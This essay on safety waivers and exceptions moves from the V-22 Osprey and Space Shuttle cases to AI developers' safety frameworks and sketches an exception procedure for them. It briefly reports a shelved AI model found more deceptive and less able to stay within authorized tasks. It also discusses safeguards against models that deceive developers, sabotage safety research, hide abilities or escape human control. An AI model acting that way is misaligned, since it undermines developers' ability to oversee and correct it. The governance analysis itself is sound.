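Even if each of the 12 risks were at the bottom of its band, together they would cause 12 catastrophes per million flight hours, or one every 83,000 hours. The grades for individual risks would not show this total. The estimates may be too high, since the fleet has flown more than 700,000 hours and at that rate should have had about eight catastrophes from these causes, not three. But someone still needed to add up the risks and compare the total with the record, and NAVAIR did not require this.

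According to its review, NAVAIR enforced its airworthiness standards rigorously when it first certified an aircraft but did not regularly reassess how much risk had accumulated since. McDonald's *NAVAIR review uncovers safety and readiness issues in V-22 tiltrotor* lists four factors behind the Osprey's problems, including standards for assessing accumulated risk and for how fast a program should retire risks. According to Air Force Times, the review found that some risks had no airworthiness standards. Likewise, nobody at NASA had to judge the shuttle's waivers as a whole.

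The most serious known danger was impurities in the gearbox steel. They had cracked gears in 22 cases since 2006, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). In November 2023 a gear failed catastrophically on an Air Force Osprey off Japan, and all eight people on board died. According to The Air Current, NAVAIR had known of the risk for more than a decade but had not told the operators.

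The Air Current reported in 2024 that some of the program's written assessments assumed pilots would land promptly when a detector found metal chips in the gearbox oil. In practice, pilots had considerable discretion, because such alerts do not always mean danger. Few people outside NAVAIR had seen the assessments. In effect, the assessments relied on a compensating measure that nobody had told pilots to carry out.

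The program office formally accepted the overall risk from the impurities in March 2024, the month the Osprey returned to flight after a three-month grounding. It also changed procedures and tightened landing criteria. A purer steel should cut this kind of failure by 85 percent, according to an internal assessment that The Air Current reviewed, but the risk would stay in the same class. Defense One (2025) reported that the full gearbox fix will take until 2034.

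This sequence counts against the view that formal approval is what makes risk seem normal. Engineers had recorded the danger and the services had tolerated it for years before the formal acceptance of March 2024, which came with stricter limits. Foam strikes like the one that destroyed Columbia also came to seem normal without a waiver. In both cases, familiarity and a run of safe flights were enough, though approval may still reinforce the effect.

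The evidence for a shortage of resources is stronger. Program and service officials told the GAO that fixes had stalled because of shifting funding priorities, difficult engineering and too few aircraft available for modification. Maintainers were overworked, and new pilots were completing training faster than before. Squadrons had raised these problems as top safety issues, but the program office considered them outside the scope of its process because the services control personnel and training. The process therefore omitted some conditions that may have made the listed hazards harder to manage.

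Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, argues that such shortages are driving up accident rates across military aviation and that the GAO unfairly singled out one aircraft. He notes that from 2015 to 2024 the Marine Corps version had about 2.56 Class A accidents, the most serious kind, per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the Marine average of 2.67. The GAO combined Class A with the next most serious class and found that the Marine Osprey's rate rose from 8.58 in 2015–2022 to 13.93 in 2023–2024. By that measure, it was among the ten worst of 21 Navy Department aircraft in nine years out of ten. Both sets of figures can be right, and they leave it uncertain how far the Osprey's accepted risks have led to extra crashes.

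The open risks are also only part of the program's record. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) counted 176 safety-related hardware changes completed since 2006 and 56 under way. NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the aircraft was airworthy under existing controls and promised "clear risk thresholds". But it also reported that little had come of safety reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 because they had no means of tracking whether anyone acted on them. All five recommendations in GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) were still open in July 2026.

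### What accident reports leave out

Investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, so they rarely study organizations that had just as many waivers and no disaster. The 2011 article in the *Harvard Business Review* has this problem. Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes its central finding, that multiple near misses came before "every disaster and business crisis we studied." This does not show how likely an organization with near misses is to have a disaster.

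Suppose nine in ten organizations doing dangerous work have long lists of waivers, and the waivers make no difference to safety. Investigators would still find a long list at the organization involved in nine in ten accidents. To learn whether waivers contribute to accidents, they would have to compare those organizations with similar ones that had no accident, or follow one organization as its list grew or shrank.

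Hindsight makes this worse. An article for AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, observes that until something bad happens, most people see near misses as false alarms. Afterwards, the one that resembles the accident looks like an obvious warning, and people forget the many that led nowhere. A presidential commission would not have given a 1983 waiver a chapter in its report if the part it covered had never failed.

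Unapproved departures are even harder to study, because there is often nothing to count. In early 2024 NAVAIR had the services' Osprey logbooks checked and found more than 40 safety-critical parts that had stayed in use beyond their airworthiness life limits. NAVAIR presented this as a failure to follow procedures. Without the check, the parts would not have appeared in any tally of accepted risk. Unapproved departures seem likely to be more dangerous than approved ones, because nobody has examined them. If they are, accident reports that concentrate on the paperwork for approved departures will blame the wrong kind.

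A long list of recorded exceptions may be a sign of honesty. Laird argues something similar about the Osprey, which he calls one of the most transparent programs in the Pentagon. He argues that less open programs with similar or worse records attract less criticism because they give critics less to quote. The GAO could calculate a median age of nine years only because the Osprey program had dated its assessments, and the Rogers Commission could count six waivers of the shuttle's launch constraint only because someone had recorded them.

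This is a good reason not to punish an organization for having a long list. It is a weaker defense of its managers, who had the same records before the accident and could have done the same arithmetic. Records help prevent accidents only if someone with the power to stop the operation reads them in time.

### Warning signs that an organization can measure

The number of waivers is a poor measure of danger, but some features of the waivers are more informative. The cases in the table support five such features, and the last column gives a reason each can mislead.

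| Warning sign | What to measure | Supporting case | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Time since anyone last checked the reasons | Osprey risks unresolved for a median of nine years | The waiver for Challenger's booster joint was less than three years old |
| Renewals | Consecutive renewals without a fix | Six waivers in a row of the shuttle's launch constraint | Thousands of similar drone exemptions showed mainly that the rules were out of date |
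| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the authority refuses or sends back | A shuttle booster manager who could not recall refusing to waive a constraint | Applicants may drop weak requests before filing them |
| Unfinished compensating measures | Share of promised precautions that are in force | Osprey assessments that assumed prompt landings; Navy plans that offered only a new training date | A precaution can be in force and do harm, as the shuttle's leak check may have done |
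| Approver's independence | Share of approvals by people who also answer for the schedule | The booster project manager who waived his own constraint | An independent approver may know only what the applicant wrote |

Unfinished compensating measures are probably the most useful sign, because recognising them does not require a theory of how people perceive risk. If an authority accepts a hazard on the assumption that pilots will land promptly, but the flight manual does not tell them to, the risk is higher than the authority accepted. Anyone can check this before an accident by comparing the approval with the manual.

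Renewals are most worrying when the condition is getting worse or the reasons no longer match the evidence, as happened with the shuttle's nozzle joint. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the original reasons with the latest inspection results. The near-miss experiments are some reason to choose a reviewer who did not approve the earlier renewals, though they did not test this.

A refusal rate is weak evidence of how carefully an authority reviews requests when there have been only a few. A careful authority that refuses one request in 20 on average would still approve ten in a row about 60 percent of the time. It would approve 60 in a row less than 5 percent of the time, so after a run that long it is reasonable to ask whether anyone is judging the requests.

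The evidence that an independent approver helps comes mainly from comparing NASA with a few safer organizations, and it is only suggestive. Even an independent engineer could have correctly approved every hazard on the Osprey's list without being asked about tired maintainers or inexperienced crews.

People can also improve all five measures by not asking for relief. A manager whose bonus depends on having few old waivers can fix the underlying problems or stop reporting them. An organization can tell which has happened by inspecting a sample of the work, as NAVAIR did with the logbooks, and counting the departures that have no approval. If waivers fall while unapproved departures rise, the list is shorter because people have gone back to breaking the rules silently.

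## What AI safety frameworks allow and what developers have done

A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes and, like NASA, writes for itself. The developer names abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. It promises to have certain safeguards in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. If the safeguards are not ready, it is supposed to wait.

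Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. No regulator grants exemptions from a framework, so any exemption would have to come from the company itself, and it matters who there can approve one.

### Who may change, approve and report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic briefs on its risks.

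The same two people decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead with a model. They need approval from the board and the trust only when their case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. A chief executive is responsible for revenue and schedule as well as safety, so the decision is not independent by NASA's standard.

Anthropic's arrangements for reporting breaches are more careful. Staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously or by name, to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, staff must also be able to send it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

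Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's frameworks are less detailed on most of these points.

| Framework | Who changes it | Who decides on a model | How staff report breaches | What the company publishes |
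|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and scaling officer propose, board approves | Chief executive and scaling officer | Anonymous or named reports to a choice of recipients | Risk reports every three to six months; a log of policy changes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Leadership, on the group's advice | Company-wide policy on raising concerns | Test results and reasons for release |
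| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No named approver | Corporate governance bodies | No channel of its own | Model cards and framework reports |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes | Executive officers or their delegates | Existing company channels, with anonymity | Documentation for each model |

None of these four versions has a clause that lets someone excuse one model from one rule until a set date, though several frameworks have had similar clauses.

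### The emergency clause of 2023

Anthropic's first policy said the company could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response" in an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would present its case to the public as far as possible.

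The FAA's emergency rule for pilots is narrower than Anthropic's clause, since a pilot may break a rule only as far as the emergency requires. Anthropic's clause had no such limit, set no end date and did not say who would declare the emergency. It would also have loosened the restrictions in general, whereas a waiver, exemption or deviation lifts a particular one. The clause was absent from version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, and it is not in version 3.4.

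### Clauses about rivals

The 2023 policy also defined a model's danger relative to a world without other advanced AI, to avoid a "race to the bottom." A footnote explained that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

Under a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

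OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. If it could rigorously confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It would first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

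These clauses rely on the argument Boeing made for the 737 MAX 7, that a new product is acceptable because others already in service are no safer. The argument is stronger for AI, because a stolen or misused model can harm people anywhere, so a careful developer may achieve little by holding back alone. But it is also easy to abuse, because each company can point to another, and nobody outside has to agree that the rival's system is as dangerous as the company claims. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's guards against this. If two companies both kept to it, neither could lower its safeguards to match the other's.

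OpenAI's clause was still in its framework on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the 2025 version to a new model. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic's policy no longer contains the footnote, but the reasoning behind it now shapes the whole policy. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations alone, except in two cases set out in an appendix. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make strong safety arguments for theirs, it will delay development and release as needed to meet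 a similar standard.

### Interim measures and later reports

The clause most like ordinary relief from a rule was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model needed safeguards at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and the company could not put them in place immediately, the chief executive and the scaling officer could approve interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance but could be faster or simpler, such as storing the model on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

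This clause had much in common with the FAA's alternative method of compliance, including a test of equivalence and named approvers. The two approvers had to share their plan with the board and the trust, and the measures would last until the full safeguards were ready. The clause did not set a fixed end date or require an approver from outside management. Version 3.0 removed it along with the fixed lists of required safeguards for future models.

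A reporting rule has replaced it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic either keeps to the safeguards described in its latest risk report, or tracks noteworthy deviations and generally discloses them in a later report. Reports come out every three to six months and cover the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A deviation that began the day after one report's cutoff could therefore remain undisclosed for about seven months. The company promises a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but makes no such promise about temporary ones.

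Version 3.4 mentions exempting trusted users from the classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. A vaccine laboratory, for instance, may need answers that the filters would block. Version 2.2 required the company to show that other controls on such users, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. These standing exceptions exempt a customer from a safeguard, but the company must still follow its policy.

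### Holding models back

Developers have stopped, changed their rules and missed their own requirements, but there is no public example of a developer granting itself formal, time-limited relief from its framework.

The clearest case of a developer stopping is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

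The decision was costly for a company under commercial pressure, which makes it good evidence that internal standards can constrain a developer. It is harder to tell which rule OpenAI was following, because the 2025 framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for its tendency to deceive. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI applied a written standard or its managers used their judgment.

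Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had also paused, without a reported failure. It stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 did not require this pause but leaves the company free to make one. Under the 2023 policy, a pause was mandatory whenever the company's ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safety procedures for them. By 2026, the chief executive could decide to pause and could presumably reverse that decision.

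### Changing a rule before it applies

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which required protection against the theft of model weights by most attackers. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

The standard's old wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording also excluded any "sophisticated insider," which Anthropic defined as someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. The standard still covered other employees, but no longer those best placed to steal a model.

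Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons scenarios behind the standard involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) than from theft. Second, it judged that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. The first reason is plausible as a claim about which route is more likely. The second is less convincing, because one employee selling the weights would be enough, and the buyers could cheaply train the safeguards out of the model.

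Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected to the timing, arguing that a company should not weaken a requirement just before it has to meet it. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it would have failed the earlier wording. If so, it could have used the interim measures clause, which would have required other protections against those insiders until it complied. Changing the rule removed the requirement for every later model as well.

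Anthropic followed its own procedure for changes and published the new text with its reasons. By contrast, the FAA's directive on the 737's skin took 15 months and a round of public comments. A company that can change a safety rule by a board vote has little reason to ask for relief from it.

Anthropic had made a similar change two months earlier, in March 2025. Its 2023 policy had promised tests for the next safety level, ASL-4, before the company trained any ASL-3 model. Version 2.1 dropped that promise on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels.

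Version 3.0 went much further, replacing most of the binding safeguards with public goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies might set the pace, though it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen." The old policy had also become harder to apply. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before Version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult."

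*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, argued that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments that a company will not follow. It left open whether the rewritten policy would do more good than harm. GovAI thought this depended on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies reacted, and worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily have taken it for a promise the company could not back out of.

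Version 3.4 has one provision against convenient changes, under which Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a safety goal less ambitious simply because it cannot reach it. The company also lists removed goals on a public page, with its reasons for removing them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows, for example, that in October Anthropic retired a goal for finding jailbreaks, having met it almost three months early.

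A developer can also tighten its rules as a model approaches a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security for research, partly in response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to Constantin, the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. Anthropic's change in May 2025 had similar timing, so timing alone is a poor test of whether a change is self-serving.

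### Missed requirements at Anthropic in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had not fully met it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, without updating the policy.
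- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required.

The buffer, the gap between the level that triggers a warning and the level that is dangerous, is probably the most important of these. The 2023 policy measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power a model would have needed to perform as well without improvements in method. Anthropic had to test after every fourfold increase, and the tests were supposed to give a warning at about one sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 120 units, the warning should come at 20. A model that passes at 19 units would be tested again by 76, still below the dangerous level. If the warning came only at 60,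 a model could pass at 59 and reach 236 before its next test.

Anthropic said its techniques could not yet predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That is very likely true of the three-day delay, but the company was assessing its own conduct.

Nobody had approved these departures in advance, and the public learned of them only from the review. They were not entirely silent, because an internal report had recorded the weak testing techniques. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a list that no law then required. But the same announcement introduced a new version of the policy, under which most of the shortfalls would no longer count as violations. The new version set the testing interval at six months and did not require a particular buffer. Both changes had sensible reasons, but they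 meant that nobody had to decide whether to accept a late test once while keeping the old deadline for the next one.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, and therefore California law, by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that month that the framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

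OpenAI denied any breach. In the safety report it published with the model, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when strong cyber abilities occurred with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to its tests and its Safety Advisory Group, the model lacked such autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

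The critics answered that the text was clear. They also doubted OpenAI's evidence, because its tests measured long-range autonomy only indirectly and an earlier, weaker model had already done very well on a leading test of long tasks. They had a good case about the text, since a rule for models with High cyber ability naturally reads as applying to all of them. OpenAI's interpretation may still have been what the drafters intended, and may even be a better rule.

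OpenAI published its interpretation, so if this was a breach, it was not a silent one. But the company interpreted the rule in its own favor as it released the model, without having clarified the text beforehand. Anthropic had likewise called its policy ambiguous in two of its four shortfalls in 2024, and its scaling officer is explicitly allowed to make judgment calls about what the policy means. A developer can thus interpret a rule instead of seeking a waiver, without identifying a departure, proposing a compensating measure or setting an end date.

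### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

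The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report concerns. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

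If SB 53 had already applied in 2024, Anthropic's late tests could have violated it even though the risk was small. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, the change would have been lawful because the company published its reasons at once. The law is harder on a small, temporary breach than on a permanent weakening of the rule, which gives a cautious company reason to keep its framework vague and change it early.

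Whether a departure from a safety framework breaks the law also depends on which document the law covers. Anthropic deals with statutes such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the California and European requirements, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A developer could probably depart from one of those additional practices without breaking the law, provided it did not mislead anyone about it.

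New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53, and it too requires developers to comply with a published framework and justify material changes to it. It is stricter than SB 53 on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and on penalties, which rise to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

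The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most extensive requirements on noncompliance. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines under the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. Signatories must assess their framework at least every 12 months, recording each time they did not follow it, the reasons, and any corrective measures. They must also log any changes to the framework and the reasons for them, and give the EU's AI Office the updated version within five business days.

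The Code also has something like an equivalence test, which lets a signatory replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. But this applies to the Code's list and does not excuse a company from following its own framework.

None of the three sets of rules provides for temporary relief. A developer in California that expected to miss one of its own requirements for a month could lawfully hold the model back, or publish a weaker framework with a justification and republish the original a month later. If it did neither, it would risk a penalty.

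## What an exception procedure for an AI safety framework would contain

A developer that expected to fail to meet one of its own safety rules for a month could ask for a month's relief, if its framework had a procedure for that. Few people seem to have argued publicly for or against such a procedure. Researchers have mostly asked whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside checks because customers, governments and the public often cannot tell whether companies comply. Such a review can find departures from a framework, but it does not decide whether to permit them. Arguments about formal relief therefore have to draw mainly on other industries and on what AI developers have done so far.

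### The case for a procedure

Without an exception procedure, a developer that cannot meet a rule has to stop, break the rule silently or rewrite it. Rewriting is the easiest of these and has the longest effect, because it lifts the requirement for every later model as well. An exception can cover one model for a set period. When it expires, the rule applies again unless someone makes a case for more time, whereas restoring a rewritten rule requires someone to propose what will look like a new burden.

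An exception procedure would also let a developer write stricter rules. For example, a developer could safely promise tests at a fixed interval if it had a lawful way to ask for a few more days. Under California's SB 53, a developer that followed an exception procedure written into its framework would arguably be complying. A court might disagree, especially if the developer had granted itself exceptions freely.

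Requiring formal requests would also make it harder for developers to interpret rules in their own favor. To request relief for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to name the missing safeguards and show why the model was safe without them.

Whether relief makes anyone safer depends mostly on what developers would otherwise do. Let *r* be the risk of a departure made under relief, with its conditions, and *R* the risk of the same departure without conditions. Suppose that developers without a procedure would stop in a share *p* of cases and go ahead without conditions in the rest. The average risk is then (1 − *p*)*R*. If an authority granted every request, the risk would be *r*, so the procedure would make things safer when:

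*r* < (1 − *p*)*R*

If the conditions attached to an exception remove three quarters of the risk, the procedure helps as long as developers would have stopped in fewer than three quarters of the cases without it. If the conditions remove no risk, as was roughly the case with the US Navy's plans to reschedule training, the procedure does harm whenever anyone would otherwise have stopped. Refusing the worst requests improves the result, and attracting requests that nobody would otherwise have thought of makes it worse.

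Nobody knows *p* for AI developers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before having to meet it, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that a developer would be granting exceptions to itself. The FAA earns nothing when Boeing delivers an aircraft, but the executives who run an AI company's safety procedures usually want the model released. They would want an exception most when a rival was about to release a better model.

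Competition pushes a company to rewrite its rules as well as to seek exceptions, and a rewrite does not require it to propose a compensating measure or an end date. A framework could also bar applicants from citing a rival's plans as a reason for an exception. That would help a little, but an applicant under pressure can nearly always find another reason, so this defense of exceptions depends on an approver who is not under the same pressure.

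A second objection is that some harms from AI cannot be undone. If an exemption for an airliner turns out to be a mistake, the regulator can ground the aircraft before most of the possible harm occurs. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them or the public has downloaded them. An end date on an exception limits how long the developer may depart from the rule, but has no effect on copies already out.

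The objection that an exception procedure encourages its own use is harder to answer. Staff who would have insisted on stopping might be told to file a request instead. Each exception that passed without incident might also make the next one feel safer, as near misses did in the rover and hurricane experiments, though nobody has tested whether approved exceptions have this effect. A framework could limit the effect by capping the number of exceptions in force for any one model and refusing a second renewal however good the reasons. These limits would sometimes force a developer to stop over something trivial, but that seems acceptable while nobody knows how developers would use the procedure.

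### Rules that nobody can waive

A framework can answer the objection about irreversible harm by allowing no exceptions to some rules, as the committee that audited the space shuttle's waivers recommended for most launch criteria.

A workable test of whether a rule can be waived is whether the developer could undo the departure as soon as permission for it ended. A company can switch off an internal tool, withdraw a model from its customers or run a late test, but it cannot take back published weights or a stolen copy. By this test, nobody should be able to waive a rule against publishing the weights of a model with catastrophic abilities, or the main protections against their theft. The requirement to test a model at all before outsiders use it should not be waivable either, because without results nobody can judge the risk of the departure. The duties to record departures truthfully and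 to use an independent approver should also be impossible to waive, because the rest of the procedure depends on them.

The list of requirements that allow no exceptions has to be short, and the company has to be able to meet every requirement on it, as shipyards could with the Navy's submarine rules. If a framework required protection that no company could yet provide against the best-equipped spy agencies, and allowed no exceptions, the developer would have to stop. Managers who were unwilling to stop would rewrite the rule or ignore it.

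A list of rules that can never be waived does little to bind a board that can remove a rule from it at its next meeting. A framework could require several months' public notice before a removal took effect, and keep the rule in force for any model already in training.

### The procedure step by step

A team that expects to break a rule files a request beforehand. In it, the team quotes the rule, names the model, states how long the exception would last and explains why it cannot comply. As at NASA, each request covers one rule and includes proposed replacement text. Any employee who foresees the problem should be able to start a request, because the responsible manager may prefer not to.

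In some emergencies, engineers don't have time to ask for approval before departing from a safety rule. For example, they might have to shut down a monitoring system to stop an intruder who is using it. The procedure could borrow from aviation's emergency rule for pilots and let engineers depart from the safety rule only as far as the emergency requires. They would have to report the departure, perhaps within a day.

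The applicant would then compare the model operating under the exception with the same model in full compliance, not with competitors' models. The applicant would also submit all relevant test results, including unfavorable ones, and list the tests nobody has run. Gaps in the evidence should count against the request, because otherwise an applicant can benefit from not investigating, as those who wrote the space shuttle's waivers could.

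This comparison is much easier for some rules than for others. A reviewer can judge whether an isolated network protects weights as well as the required system would, but it is harder to judge whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this and that developers do not make standardized safety claims that outsiders could verify or refute. A model may do well on the tests only because it was trained to. If Cotra is right, an honest reviewer could rarely find that an alternative was as safe as an alignment rule, and should refuse the exception when they cannot.

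The approver must not be responsible for the release date and must give written reasons. The framework should set a deadline for the decision and treat the request as refused if the deadline passes without one. If the exception is approved, a named senior manager must accept the remaining risk, as at NASA.

Compensating measures have to be working before the departure starts, and someone outside the applicant's team checks that they are. Depending on the rule, the developer might limit who can use the model, tighten its filters or have people review more of its output.

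Relief also needs an end date, with a consequence if it expires, such as stopping training or withdrawing the model. A date alone may not be enough, because a model can change a lot in a few weeks. According to a letter from Anthropic (White, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. At that pace, a month's relief would allow about twice as much change as it would have during that period. Relief should therefore end on the date or after a set amount of further training, whichever comes first. If the developer wants to renew it, a different reviewer should compare the original reasons with the latest results.

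The developer then publishes the rule, the reasons, the conditions and the approver's name. It should do so when the exception takes effect, not in its next periodic report. Security exceptions need different treatment because publishing details of an unrepaired weakness would mainly help attackers. The company could tell its board and the authorities at once, publish the fact that it has granted a security exception, and give the details after the repair.

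Every granted exception goes into a register, along with refused requests and any unapproved departures found in spot checks. The approver reads all the entries for a model together before each release. This takes little time with five entries, and the managers of the shuttle and the Osprey had no such step.

The last step would be to review any rule that is repeatedly waived. For example, if three exceptions to the same rule were granted within a year, the rule's owner would have to propose an amendment or explain why the rule should stay. Three is an arbitrary threshold, but having one is better than waiting until 5,000 exceptions have been granted, as the FAA did with camera drones.

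However, this step would let a developer whose request was refused get its board to change the rule instead. The framework should therefore provide that a rule change made after a refusal does not apply to the model for which the exception was refused.

### Two invented requests

In the first of two invented cases, a developer's framework requires it to test its most capable model for dangerous abilities in biology every 90 days. The next tests are due on June 1. On May 28 a cooling failure shuts down the isolated computers that run the tests. The repair will take more than a week, and the developer asks for ten extra days, until June 11.

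The framework also forbids more than a fourfold growth in effective compute between tests. By June 1 effective compute will have grown 1.6-fold since the last round, which found the model well short of the warning level. If growth continues at the same rate, the total by June 11 will be:

1.6^(100/90) ≈ 1.69

This is far below the limit. If effective compute had already grown 3.8-fold, ten more days would bring it to about 4.4-fold, and the developer would have to pause training to have any case for an exception.

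The approver grants the request but does not rely on this figure alone, because a new training technique might teach the model something dangerous without much additional compute. The conditions are:

- The developer runs the tests that do not need the isolated computers by June 1, and sends the approver the results.
- It releases no new version of the model until the full results are in.
- Training stops on June 11, or at twofold growth if that comes sooner, unless the model has passed by then.
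- The next round is still due on August 30, 90 days after the original deadline.

The head of testing is responsible for the conditions and, unlike the Navy's captains, has the power to carry them out, including by stopping training. The last condition keeps one delay from moving the whole timetable. Anthropic, by contrast, lengthened the interval between tests after its overdue tests in 2024.

The second invented request comes from a developer whose new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its framework allows the release of such a model only if no single employee can copy the weights. The system that enforces this will take another eight weeks to build. A rival is launching next week, so the developer asks to release the model now and finish the system later. It offers to log all access to the weights in the meantime and review the log every morning. It also points out that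 nobody has stolen any weights in the 14 months since it began keeping records.

The approver refuses because the company would learn of a theft from the log only after the weights had been taken, and the end of the eight weeks would not undo it. The rival's launch is not a ground for relief.

The clean record is weak evidence too. At the 95 percent confidence level, zero thefts in 14 months is compatible with a true rate as high as about one every five months. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft in eight weeks would be about one in three. The real risk is probably much lower, but the record alone cannot establish that. The company might also have missed a theft, and its earlier models were less worth stealing.

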